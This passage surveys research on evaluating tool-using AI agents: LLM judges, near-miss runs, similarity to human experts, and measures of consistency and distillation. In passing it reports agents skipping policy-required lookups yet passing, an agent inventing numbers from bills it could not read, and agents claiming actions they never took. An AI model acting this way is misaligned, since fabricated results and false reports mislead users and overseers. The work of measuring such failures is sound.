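Verma and colleagues tested the simpler approach of asking a judge to assign their four scores from the request and the tool descriptions. They generated 3,808 office workflows, in areas such as IT support and contract management, and wrote easy, medium and hard versions of each request. Five models planned the tool calls. Six judges then scored the plans with and without the reference, and Verma and colleagues measured how close the judges' scores were to the program's.

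On hard requests without a reference, agreement averaged 78% to 80% for every judge, from a 20-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues describe a range of 77% to 82% and regard it as a limit that a larger judge can't raise. Agreement varied much more with the model that planned the calls, from roughly 70% for the weakest to 84% for Llama 3.3 70B.

The judges' prompt may explain this, because it set full marks as the default. If a judge always gave full marks, its agreement with the program would equal the average mark the program gave, so better plans would raise agreement even if the judge assessed nothing. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, agreement rose by four to six points for the two weakest planners and by at most one point for the others. It remains unclear how much the judges' own assessments added to the default.

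Giving a judge the reference doesn't always help either. It lowered agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and by 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly because the judges marked down plans ordered differently from the reference. Verma and colleagues conclude that these judges follow the reference too closely. But on one planner's output, a reference from an unrelated task lowered Gemini's agreement no more than the correct one did, which is odd if Gemini was following the reference closely.

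Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, found a more specific weakness in judges that check arguments one at a time. Seven judges accepted correct values less often when the values didn't appear in the text they were given. In one example, an agent requested details of a rental car using an ID from an earlier search. The judge's input included only the first 1,000 characters of the search result, which left out the ID, and all four judges shown in the example rejected the ID. Cutting long results like this is common.

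Missing text explains only part of the problem. On a benchmark where no text was cut, the judges accepted correct default values 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation, even though the tool's description stated the defaults. When Ma and colleagues hid the source of the correct value in another test and left a wrong value visible, the four judges they tested tended to score the wrong value higher.

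Searching the log for passages that support a value can make judges less accurate. When Ma and colleagues added every passage containing the proposed value, three of the four judges accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong arguments. The fourth, Qwen3.8 27B, accepted only two. The airline run could mislead a judge in the same way, because B-4471 appears in the customer's profile. A better method is to have a separate model read the full log, without seeing the agent's argument, and write down what the value should be. In the test with hidden sources, this raised the judges' AUROC from chance or below to at least 0.98.

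### Correct results from careless runs

The agent that cancelled B-4417 without looking it up got the right result because the customer told the truth. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, measure how often this happens. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model translates the company's policy into small guard programs. The one for cancellations, for example, looks up the booking and tests whether the customer made it within 24 hours.
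2. For every call in a finished run that changes data, another program replays the guard with the same arguments.
3. Whenever the guard looks something up, the program searches the agent's earlier calls for that lookup or any other that returned the same information.
4. If it finds none and the final database is correct, the run is a near miss.

The third step makes this much fairer than a fixed reference, because `list_bookings` would count as well as `get_booking`.

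Rabinovich and colleagues ran agents built on six models four times each on 50 corrected airline tasks. Near misses made up 8% to 17% of the runs that contained at least one data-changing call. The share was highest for GPT-5 (17 of 98 runs) and lowest for Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-oss-120b. These totals include failed runs, so near misses would make up a larger share of the successful runs that changed data.

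The estimate depends heavily on the program that searches for equivalent lookups. One author labelled about 400 runs by hand. A search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched those labels perfectly, but one written by GPT-5.1 Codex wrongly flagged so many runs that the estimated rate was 17% to 20% of all runs instead of 7%. The check that agents skipped most often was one of two lookup tools that Rabinovich and colleagues had added to the benchmark. Agents could get the same information from a flight search, so the omissions are probably real, but the original benchmark would have given a somewhat different count.

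*PolicyGuide* (2026) adapted the measure to count calls. In successful runs, an ordinary agent skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of its data-changing calls in airline tasks and 47.6% in shop tasks. These figures are not comparable with the 8% to 17% because the unit and the set of runs differ.

How serious such omissions are depends on the rule. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with a perfect score on τ²-Bench. In 128 of 140 runs by a Claude model, it found 449 cases where the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which breaks the benchmark's rules but probably harms nobody. Cao and colleagues describe a much worse failure. A customer asked about a trip from Philadelphia to New York, but the agent checked a different reservation, saw that its flight had landed and transferred her to a human on that basis, without ever opening the right reservation.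 The run received full marks because the database was supposed to stay unchanged.

A judge that reads only the request and the final reply can't detect most of these faults, although its scores may make it appear to. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) wrote a scripted support agent that handles every case correctly, then planted a single fault in copies of its runs. In 175 of the faulty runs, the customer still got the right refund or escalation. Qwen 2.5 14B, shown only the request and reply, flagged 45% of these runs.

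The same judge also flagged 33% of the clean runs. When Mohammadi compared faulty runs with the clean runs they came from, the judge flagged the faulty ones only about 5 percentage points more often. For most types of fault, the reply was identical in both versions, so the judge could not tell them apart.

The same model did far better when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one. It flagged 77% of the 175 faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. In all the runs it missed, the agent had added an invented promise to its reply, such as saying it had cancelled a subscription that didn't exist. The instructions also mattered. When the model saw every step but had to grade only the reply, it missed nearly a third of the faults that left the reply unchanged.

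The judge that checked every step caught a smaller share of real mistakes than of planted ones. Mohammadi also let a model run the support desk for 60 cases, and fixed rules found faults in 13 of them. The judge caught six of those 13. It had caught 44 of 50 when Mohammadi planted faults of the same general kind, in which the agent stops too early.

### Do good tool-use scores predict success?

Models that score higher on tool-use metrics also tend to answer more requests correctly. For the ten models that He and colleagues tested on hard requests, the correlation with final accuracy is about 0.85 for exact match and 0.90 for inclusion. Ten models are too few to show that inclusion predicts accuracy better. Exact match can also rank two models in the wrong order. GPT-5 mini had a lower exact match than Gemini 2.5 Flash but answered many more requests correctly, perhaps because it used sequences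 of tool calls that weren't in the reference or answered from memory.

A correlation across models is weak evidence about individual runs, because stronger models tend to do better at everything. Evidence from individual runs is more limited. *SABER* and Im's simple rule both link success to whether the agent made the expected changes to the data, but the calls that make those changes directly affect the outcome. An extra lookup, which only reads data, probably matters much less.

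An agent can avoid forbidden actions and still fail its task, since even an agent that does nothing avoids them. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) tested agents after a change in policy. In 28 of 44 runs, the agent attempted none of the forbidden actions that the researchers monitored, but it completed the task in only 10 of those 28.

Verma and colleagues had people check the program's scores on 120 hard requests, with one annotator per request. The annotators agreed with 92.7% of the individual scores, but with only 82.5% of those for argument structure. The program had penalised optional arguments that the tool allows, while the annotators accepted them. Some disagreements about tool selection also involved equivalent tools or defensible extra calls. The overall agreement supports using the program to measure whether a plan is well formed. It doesn't show that people would rate the resulting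 service highly, since nobody carried out the plans.

### When a low score means a fault

Mohammadi's support desk shows that a rule requiring every tool in a prescribed order can look much better in testing than in use. The rule caught all 50 runs in which the scripted agent had used the wrong tool, and it raised no false alarms on clean scripted runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 real-model runs that the other rules had passed. Some of those 27 may contain real faults that the other rules don't cover, but a rule that flags more than half of such runs is not much use for finding failures.

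Tool-use metrics should distinguish extra calls that change something from those that don't. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that an agent built on Qwen3 235B made changes outside the reference in 54% of 114 telecom runs. The policy allowed all of these changes, but the customers had not asked for them. In 49 runs, the agent had switched on roaming. A customer may care about such changes even if the original problem is solved, but a call-error rate or a list of forbidden actions would not reveal them.

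Matching calls can also expose a fault in the test itself. In one case from Vaghasiya and colleagues, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what her other flights would cost. The agent made all five expected calls, left the database correct and answered $708. It failed because the answer key demanded $1,628, which included the cancelled reservations. When every call matches the reference and the run still fails, the answer key is a good place to look first. (The audit lists this flight booking among its shop tasks, so it has a few errors of its own.)

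For the airline request, three rules would do better than any of the scores in the first table. The agent must cancel B-4417, an earlier call must have returned the time of purchase, and no other data may change. Like the subgoals in OSWorld-Pro, these rules don't prescribe the exact steps. The agent that cancelled B-4471 breaks the first and third rules, the agent that skipped the lookup breaks only the second, and the agent that used `list_bookings` passes. The rules don't penalise the flight search, but a developer who minds the delay can count it separately. However, somebody has to write such rules for each type of request and update the list of equivalent lookups as the tools change.

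## Does an agent that acts like a human expert perform better?

A company with good support staff has thousands of recorded customer conversations, and it could grade an agent by how closely it acts like the staff in them. This method needs no answer key, and it covers choices that the final database does not show, such as when to ask a question and when to pass the customer to a colleague. But an expert's habits may have little to do with why the expert succeeds. Similarity to experts measures quality only if agents that act more like experts also do better work, and there is fairly little evidence that they do.

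### Comparing each reply with the expert's

*The Behavior Gap* (Baidya, Das and Gao, 2025) is the most direct attempt to test the idea. Its method stops a recorded conversation between a customer and a human expert just before one of the expert's replies. The agent receives everything up to that point and writes its own reply, with or without calling tools. A program compares the two replies and then discards the agent's, so at the next turn the agent again sees only what the customer and the expert really said. This technique, known as teacher forcing, puts the agent and the expert in the same situation at every turn and needs no simulated customer.

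The comparison covers three things:

- Dialogue acts are the functions of a reply, such as giving information, asking for a missing detail or apologising. One reply can contain several, and F1 measures how well the agent's acts match the expert's.
- Tool choices also get an F1 score, based on the tools that the agent called and those that the expert seems to have used.
- For retrieved text, one score is the share of the reply's words that also appear in the text, and another is how much shorter the reply is than the text.

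Baidya and colleagues tested agents built on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B on three sets of conversations.

| Dataset | Conversations | Average turns | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | 1,000 | 14.7 | Typed requests for hotels, trains and restaurants |
| SpokenWOZ | 987 | 35.6 | Similar requests, made by phone |
| Product support | 53 | 120.2 | Real support calls about a product |

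On the support calls, the GPT-4o agent had an F1 of 0.464 for dialogue acts and only 0.139 for tools. The agents called tools more often than the experts did. They also copied more of the retrieved text and wrote longer replies, despite being prompted to be concise.

An agent can get an F1 as low as 0.139 simply by calling tools more often than the expert does. Suppose an expert uses a tool in 5 of 100 turns, and the agent calls one in 40 turns, including 3 of the expert's 5. Precision is 3/40, recall is 3/5 and F1 is 0.13, although the agent made most of the calls that the expert made. The extra calls may not be mistakes. An expert on the phone may know the product by heart and not want to keep the customer waiting, whereas an agent can look something up in seconds.

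The experts' tool choices are also uncertain, because GPT-4o inferred them from the transcripts, which may not show when an expert silently checks an account. Baidya and colleagues tested this labelling on agents' replies, for which they knew the real calls, and it had an F1 of 0.748 on the support calls. Some of the apparent mismatch between agents and experts is therefore probably labelling error.

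The finding about copying is even weaker. Baidya and colleagues assumed that the expert had retrieved the same text as the agent because both had access to the same lookup tool. On a support call, the expert may have searched for something else or not searched at all, and their reply would then naturally overlap less with the text the agent retrieved. The second score shows only that the experts' replies were shorter, since the retrieved text has the same length for both.

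Baidya and colleagues also report that the mismatch in dialogue acts grows with the complexity of the task, with an average correlation of 0.963. That correlation is based on only three datasets, and three points would produce one at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in six even if complexity and mismatch were unrelated. The complexity measure averages a score for length and a score for the variety of dialogue acts, and more variety leaves more ways to mismatch. The support calls also used a different list of acts from the two booking datasets. The correlation therefore adds little support to the idea that agents differ more from experts on harder tasks, though that may well be true.

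### Giving the agent the expert's choices

Replies that matched the expert's acts or tools mostly received higher quality scores than those that didn't. This could easily be because some turns are simple, which makes both a match and a high score more likely. For example, when a customer says goodbye, the agent and the expert both say goodbye.

Baidya and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they added either the expert's dialogue acts for the coming turn or the expert's tools to the agent's prompt. GPT-4o then graded the replies from 1 to 5 on coherence, specificity, effectiveness and satisfaction. On the support calls, scores rose by an average of 22.4% with the acts and 26.3% with the tools. A 22.4% gain would raise a score of 3 to about 3.7. The gains were smaller on the two booking datasets.

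This is better evidence than the correlation, because it compares replies to the same turns with and without the expert's choice. But the expert's choice also gives the agent information about the case. For the airline's agent, a hint that an expert would ask a question next means that something is missing, and a hint that an expert would transfer the customer means that the problem probably can't be solved in this conversation. An agent with these hints should do better even if its own way of working is nothing like an expert's.

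A fairer test would also give the agent a good next move from some other source, such as a stronger model that works differently from the experts. If that helped just as much, the benefit would come from having a good next move and not from resembling a person.

Another problem is that GPT-4o had several roles in the study. It selected the support calls by rating how the experts' replies affected customer satisfaction, then labelled the experts' acts and tools, wrote the agent's replies and graded them. If GPT-4o rates certain behaviours highly, the selected experts will tend to show those behaviours, and the agent will score higher when told to copy those experts. Baidya and colleagues checked the grader on MultiWOZ, where successful conversations received higher scores than failed ones, but they report no such check for the support calls.

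The scores also don't show that more customers had their problems solved, since no customer received the agents' replies. Three of the agent's four support tools were simulated and returned only a confirmation. For example, the agent could "share a screen" but saw nothing on it. The gain from naming those tools can't have come from anything the agent learned by using them, so it presumably came from replies that proposed a more sensible next step.

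The dataset is private, so other researchers can't check the result on the same calls. Its size is also unclear, because the main text lists 53 conversations and the appendix lists 832. If 53 is correct, there would still be thousands of replies to grade, but they would cover only 53 customers' problems.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Agents built on models from 2024 or earlier often chose a poor next move, and GPT-4o preferred the replies these agents wrote when they were told a better one. It is unclear whether this still holds, because Baidya and colleagues left out reasoning models, which may choose better moves unaided, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current agents.

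### Matching single steps and finishing the task

A more basic limitation of teacher forcing is that the agent never has to continue from its own mistakes. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, measured how much this matters. The team, from the business-phone company Dialpad, trained four small open models (4 to 14 billion parameters) to imitate 1,027 customer-support conversations. The "expert" in these conversations was GPT-5, so the study is about closeness to a good reference, not to people.

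Training made the models much more like the reference. Their average word overlap with its replies rose from 24.8 to 49.2 on a 100-point scale, and the share of turns a model judge considered successful rose from 28.5% to 47.7%. Laskar and colleagues then had the models continue from their own earlier replies. Of 77 conversations that required tools, the best model completed eight, another completed three, and the other two completed none. A judge that also looked for policy violations and wrong answers passed none of the conversations.

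Laskar and colleagues conclude that turn scores are not a reliable stand-in for completed work, but it would be fairer to say that these scores were still too low to expect whole conversations to be completed reliably. The best model was right on 54.6% of turns, and the typical conversation had six decisions. If mistakes were independent, it would get all six right only about 3% of the time. The test was strict, since a tool call had to match the reference exactly. Still, anyone looking only at the doubled overlap would have expected a much more useful agent.

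Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, explain mathematically why matching can mislead. They study agents that operate websites and phone apps, where several actions are often valid but the recording contains only one. Let m be the share of steps at which the agent takes the recorded action, and v the share at which it takes a different but valid one. Matching reveals m and not v. Yang and colleagues prove that

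success rate ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − m − v)

where H is the maximum number of steps, and C is the largest factor by which the agent visits any situation more often than it occurs in the recordings. The proof assumes that every failed run contains an invalid action, and that the agent never reaches a situation missing from the recordings.

Suppose a task takes 10 steps and C is 1. Agent A takes the recorded action 60% of the time and another valid action 38% of the time. The remaining 2% of its actions are invalid, so it succeeds on at least 80% of tasks. Agent B takes the recorded action 75% of the time and another valid action 5% of the time. It imitates the recorded person more closely, but 20% of its actions are invalid, so the formula guarantees nothing about its success rate. If agent A's choices lead it into some situation three times as often as in the recordings, C rises to 3 and its guaranteed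 success rate falls from 80% to 40%.

The undercounting can be large. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) mentions an agent whose success rate was 12% when it had to follow a recorded path and 36% when evaluated online.

The best evidence for step matching comes from *OpenCUA* (2025), which presents a set of open models for desktop agents. Its test has 100 tasks recorded by people, and the researchers added other valid actions at each step by hand. The table compares the resulting scores with success rates on OSWorld-Verified, where agents had to complete real desktop tasks within 15 steps.

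| Model | Steps that match an accepted action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

The two measures rank the models almost identically, so matching can be an easy way to predict which model will do better. The exception is OpenCUA-7B, which matches more steps than OpenAI's model but completes fewer tasks. The OpenCUA models had trained on recordings from the same collection, which probably raised their matching scores. The comparison also covers only five models.

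Once a step has several accepted answers, an agent can score well by taking valid actions that the person in the recording did not take, so the test no longer strictly measures similarity to that person.

### Similar steps with worse results

Agents can follow much the same steps as people and still do worse work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 human workers with four agents on 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. The researchers hired three people with relevant professional experience for each task. A program grouped the workers' and agents' clicks, keystrokes and commands into steps, each with a written goal, such as cleaning the data or making the slides. A language model then matched the steps, and people corrected the matches.

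Humans and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, nearly always in the same order. People working without AI tools aligned 84.0% with each other, so by this measure the agents were about as similar to people as people were to one another. Yet the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the humans'.

This is partly because a step's label gives little information about how well the agent carried it out. In one task, the agent had to extract figures from images of bills. It couldn't read them, so it invented plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet. Wang and colleagues found that in such cases the label often just restated the instruction, for example by stating that the agent had written a program to extract data from five receipts. A comparison of labels would count this as a match with a person who had read the receipts.

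The agents also looked much less human in finer detail. They wrote programs to do almost everything, including making slides and logos. Their detailed steps matched 34.9% of the steps taken by people who used programs, but only 7.1% of the steps taken by people who did not.

*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when it compared agents with 16 computer users, eight of them blind, on 30 tasks. For single actions, such as clicks and key presses, agents' similarity to the sighted users was 42.8 out of 100, compared with 86.2 among the users themselves. For methods, such as opening or editing something, the figures were 73.5 and 76.8. Whether an agent "works like a person" therefore depends heavily on the level at which its behaviour is described.

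The agents left out many of the corrections, requests for help and recoveries seen in the human recordings. An agent that makes no typing errors has nothing to correct, but one that never seeks help may carry on when it is stuck. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues measured how closely the agents resembled people, but not whether that resemblance improved the result, so their study can't show whether the omissions were more often good or bad.

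An agent can also succeed without acting like a human. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), an agent that had learned by trial and error succeeded in 43% of attempts at a door task. Evaluators who compared its behaviour with a human demonstration almost never judged the agent to be the more human-like of the two. This agent was not a language model.

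### Good reasons to work differently

Human working methods suit people, who read slowly and make mistakes in repetitive work. On tasks that both completed, Wang and colleagues' agents took 88.3% less time than the human workers, and much of that advantage probably comes from writing programs. If these agents had to click through a spreadsheet like a person, they might score higher on similarity to humans but work more slowly.

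Experts also differ from one another. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues describe three screen-reader users who converted the same kind of file. One pressed F12 to open the "Save As" window directly and needed 42 actions, while another went through the menu item by item and needed 100. An agent that used the shortcut would look wrong if the reference were the recording of the user who went through the menu. *OpenCUA* also notes that the people who made its recordings may not have known the most effective way to do a task.

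Human methods seem most useful when the agent has no good method of its own. When Wang and colleagues gave an agent a description of how a person had handled the bills, it viewed them one at a time, extracted the figures and produced a correct spreadsheet. A similar description did not help on a data-analysis task, because the agent got stuck finding the files and couldn't carry out a plan it probably already knew. Each result is a single demonstration, but Wang and colleagues checked the finished work, which Baidya and colleagues did not do in their experiment.

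### When likeness is worth having anyway

Some agents are meant to act like people. If a company uses agents in place of people to test a new website, an agent that never gets lost in a menu will miss the problems that real users have. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues warn that such an agent may complete the same tasks as people, or take as many actions, without using the interface the way they do.

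A plan that resembles one a person would write can also be easier to correct. In *Bootstrapping Human-Like Planning via LLMs*, Porfirio, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) want people to tell a household robot what to do in a sentence and then adjust its plan on a screen. If the plan is not what the user expected, someone has to explain or rework it. The researchers compared plans from four models with 40 human-written plans.

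In one of their tasks, the phone rings and the call is for a roommate. Suppose a person's plan is to pick up the phone, go to the roommate, tell them about the call and put the phone on the table. A model's plan is to go to the roommate, tell them about the call and point at the phone. The measures work as follows:

- Difference in actions counts the actions that appear in only one plan. Here there are three: picking up the phone, putting it down and pointing at it. (A second version, edit distance, also takes order into account.)
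- Similarity of the final state is 1 − (differences between the two final states)/(changes made by the person's plan). If the person's plan changes three facts and the model's plan misses only the phone's new position, similarity is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. A plan that changes nothing scores 0.
- Difference in length is 4 − 3 = 1.

The largest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose actions closer to people's than the untrained version of the much smaller Phi-4 did. Its final states were also closer to people's than those of two small models trained on human plans. The models did not differ detectably in how closely their plans matched people's in length. But Porfirio and colleagues did not have users correct the plans, so we don't know how similar a plan must be to a person's before it saves work.

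For oversight, whether people and agents divide a task into the same steps probably matters more than whether they carry out those steps in the same way. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a person found the files that the agent could not find, and the agent then did the analysis. Together they finished 68.7% faster than the person alone. This worked because the person could hand over at a step they had in common, and the agent could still write a program to do its part.

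If a company wants its agent to resemble its experts because they follow a required procedure, it should check directly whether the agent follows that procedure. Experts sometimes skip steps, and an agent that copies them faithfully will skip the same ones.

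## What does similarity between runs and between agents reveal?

Evaluators can also compare an agent's runs with one another or with other agents' runs, without needing recordings of human experts. This can help a developer check whether an agent works the same way every time, or whether a new model behaves like one they have already tested. Similarity also matters for grading, because a judge that makes the same mistakes as the agent will miss them.

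### Measuring the distance between two runs

Suppose three coding agents fix the same bug. Agent A searches, reads, edits and tests. Agent B searches, edits, reads and tests. Agent C searches, reads, searches again, reads again, edits and tests. The common ways to measure how far apart two such runs are work as follows:

- For action sets, the Jaccard distance is 1 − (different actions found in both runs)/(different actions found in either run).
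- For adjacent pairs, the same formula applies to pairs of consecutive actions, such as "read, then edit".
- Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.
- Jensen–Shannon distance compares how often the actions occur. If an action makes up a share p of one run and q of the other, and m is the average of p and q, the distance is √[½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)], summed over all actions.
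- Graph edit distance treats each call as a node with a link to the next call. It counts the changes to nodes and links that turn one graph into the other. Dividing by the total number of nodes and links in both graphs gives a number between 0 and 1.
- Cosine similarity treats each run as a list of numbers, such as the count of each action. It multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the lists (the square roots of their sums of squares). The distance is 1 minus the similarity.

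| Distance | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Action sets | 0 | 0 |
| Adjacent pairs | 1 | 0.25 |
| Edit distance | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0 | 0.14 |
| Graph edit distance | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Cosine of action counts | 0 | 0.05 |

Agent B edited the file before reading it, so it may have been guessing. Action sets, Jensen–Shannon distance and the cosine of action counts all miss this because they ignore order. A is closer to C by edit distance but closer to B by graph edit distance, because relabelling two nodes turns A's graph into B's. A claim that two agents are "80% similar" therefore means little without the name of the measure.

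### Consistent results and consistent behaviour

An agent can succeed on every run while taking different steps each time. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, measures the consistency of its results, not of its steps. Suppose two agents each succeed on 75% of runs. The first always solves the same three-quarters of the tasks, so its pass^3 is 75%. The second has a 75% chance of success on each attempt at every task, so its pass^3 is 42%.

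If six of eight attempts at a task succeeded, an evaluator can estimate pass^3 as the share of all possible groups of three attempts that contain only successes. That is 20 of the 56 groups, or 36%. Cubing the observed 75% gives 42%, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average when there are few attempts.

Pass^k measures whether an agent succeeds in all k runs, not whether it behaves the same way in each. An agent can alternate between `get_booking` and `list_bookings` and still have a perfect pass^k. If an agent wrongly cancels B-4471 in exactly the same way each time, its behaviour is perfectly consistent but its pass^k is zero.

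Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, propose a score for the consistency of behaviour. They applied it to 9,191 runs by six coding agents on SWE-bench tasks. The method has four steps:

1. A program describes each run with 12 numbers, such as its length, the share of steps with errors, and the shares spent on searching, viewing, editing and testing.
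2. A statistical model learns to predict from these numbers whether the run fixed the bug.
3. For each run, a technique called SHAP splits the prediction into 12 contributions, one for each number.
4. The score is the average cosine similarity between the contributions of every pair of runs.

Suppose the prediction of success used only two numbers, length and errors. In one run, they contribute 0.4 and 0.3 to the prediction. In a second run, they contribute 0.2 and 0.1, and the similarity between the two runs is 0.98. In a third run, length lowers the prediction and the contributions are −0.4 and 0.3, so its similarity to the first run is −0.28.

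| Agent | Success rate | Consistency across tasks | Consistency on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | 0.766 | 0.564 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 0.814 | Too few tasks |
| Llama 405B | 26% | 0.071 | 0.348 |
| Llama 70B | 17% | 0.065 | 0.305 |
| Llama 8B | 15% | 0.086 | 0.319 |

GPT-4o and Llama 405B had almost the same success rate but differed greatly in consistency. The Llama agents behaved more alike across repeated runs of one task than across different tasks. Banerjee and Raichura take this to mean that these agents have no stable strategy. But different bugs can require different steps, so low similarity across tasks isn't necessarily a fault.

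The size of the gap between agents probably depends a lot on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura used the 12 numbers on a common scale instead of SHAP contributions, all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the Llama agents no longer stood out. SHAP contributions measure departures from the average prediction, and Llama runs made up more than half of the data. An agent with unusual logs could therefore score high just because all its runs depart from the average in the same direction. The Llama agents also shared a harness, which may explain some of the gap.

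Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs were less alike on the same task than on different tasks, which is hard to explain. The same-task figure covers only 60 tasks, each with at least three attempts, and those tasks may be unusual.

For a company that wants to know whether customers will get the right result every time, pass^k is the better measure. Behavioural consistency might still help a developer notice that an update has changed how an agent works before its success rate changes, although Banerjee and Raichura did not test this.

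### Placing agents on a map without running them

Comparing many agents by their runs takes a lot of computation because each agent has to attempt every task. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this computation. They recorded 500 runs by two models in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They then gave each of 100 open models the 10,388 recorded situations and computed how likely the model would have been to take the recorded action in each. This is another use of teacher forcing.

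A model's position on the map is its list of log-probabilities for the recorded actions, with the list's average subtracted from each value. Suppose three actions have log-probabilities of −1, −2 and −3 under one model and −2, −3 and −4 under another. The second model assigns each action a lower probability, but the differences between actions are the same. Subtracting the averages therefore gives 1, 0 and −1 for both models, so they have the same position.

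The distance D between two models is the root-mean-square difference between their lists. Fujikawa and colleagues prove that for very similar agents,

divergence ≈ ½ × T × D²

where T is the average number of steps. The divergence is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that the two agents give to a run by the first. Among eight models that they compared directly, the map ranked the 28 pairs almost correctly (a rank correlation of 0.95), but its typical estimate was 7.5 times too large. The map is therefore good for finding the most similar agents but not for measuring how different two distant ones are.

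To test whether a model's position on the map predicts its success, Fujikawa and colleagues left out one model at a time and predicted its success rate from the other 99. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual success rates on 50 tasks in each environment. The first map method uses the results of the nearest models, and the second fits a linear formula to the positions.

| Environment | Model size alone | Nearest models on the map | Linear formula | Linear formula plus size |
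|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Berkeley leaderboard | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| MiniWoB++ (web pages) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

In ALFWorld, predicting a model's score from the models nearest to it on the map gave a typical error of 9 percentage points, compared with about 13 for predicting from model size and 16 for always guessing the average. This is impressive for a model that has never attempted a task. But the map came from ALFWorld runs, and for web pages, model size predicted scores better. The method also requires running the other models first.

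Neighbours on the map also act alike. In one ALFWorld task, Gemma 4 31B and ten comparison models all succeeded. Four of its five nearest neighbours took the same short route, while three of the five models closest in size took longer ones. Across all 100 models, ALFWorld neighbours had more similar action sequences than models with similar success rates, even when the neighbours came from different model families. In the other environments, the map did about as well as success rates at finding models that act alike.

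The method needs the probability a model assigns to a given text, which many commercial services don't provide, so all 100 models have public weights. Each model also attempted each task only once, so we can't tell how much of the distance between two neighbouring models comes from variation between runs of the same model.

### Habits that the task does not require

Two successful agents will share many tool calls because the task requires them. To detect distillation (training one model on another's output), *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes these calls and compares what is left.

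A tool counts as required for a task if every model that succeeded used it. It is optional if only some of them did. Tool agreement is the share of optional tools about which two agents made the same choice, whether to use the tool or to skip it. Suppose three agents cancel B-4417 correctly:

- The first calls `find_user`, `get_booking` and `cancel_booking`.
- The second does the same but also calls `search_flights`.
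- The third calls `find_user`, `list_bookings` and `cancel_booking`.

The required tools are `find_user` and `cancel_booking`, which leaves three optional ones. The first two agents made the same choice about two of the three, so their agreement is 0.67. The first and third agree only on skipping the flight search, so their agreement is 0.33. Including the required tools would raise these figures to 0.80 and 0.60. In Yang and colleagues' data, doing so raised the similarity to Claude by an average of 12.2 points for three models from other companies.

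The correction is sensible, but "required" here means only that all the successful models took the step. If one model skips an eligibility check and still gets the right result, the check is classed as optional, and two agents that follow the policy by making it appear to share a habit. Conversely, a needless call that every model makes is classed as required.

Action Graph Similarity averages tool agreement with two other scores, each a cosine similarity between three numbers:

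- Sequence habits are how often the agent reads data just before a change, how often it reads data just after one, and how often it retries a tool after an error.
- Dependency habits are the share of calls that use an earlier result, the length of the longest chain of such calls, and the share of reused results that feed at least two later calls.

The dependency score is flawed because the length of the chain, which can be 2, 3 or more, dominates the other two values, which lie between 0 and 1. Two agents with values of (0.5, 3, 0.2) and (0.9, 2, 0.5) differ on all three, yet their similarity is 0.96. This may be why 15 of the 18 models scored above 87% on it.

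Response Pattern Similarity compares wording. A language model divides each conversation into stages, such as identifying the customer or asking for confirmation, and a judge rates the similarity of each shared stage from 1 to 5. The prompt describes the judge as an expert in detecting distillation, which might bias it toward finding distillation. When a second judge scored 50 stages, its score matched the first judge's on 46% of them and was within one point on 94%.

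Yang and colleagues compared 18 models from eight companies against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in thinking mode, using 50 tasks from each of the airline, shop and telecom benchmarks. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Tool agreement | Action Graph Similarity | Response Pattern Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | 79.1% | 84.3% | 3.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81.0% | 83.0% | 3.85 |
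| Kimi K2, thinking | 82.6% | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 80.3% | 3.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9% | 79.5% | 3.15 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 76.1% | 2.70 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 77.5% | 71.5% | 2.87 |

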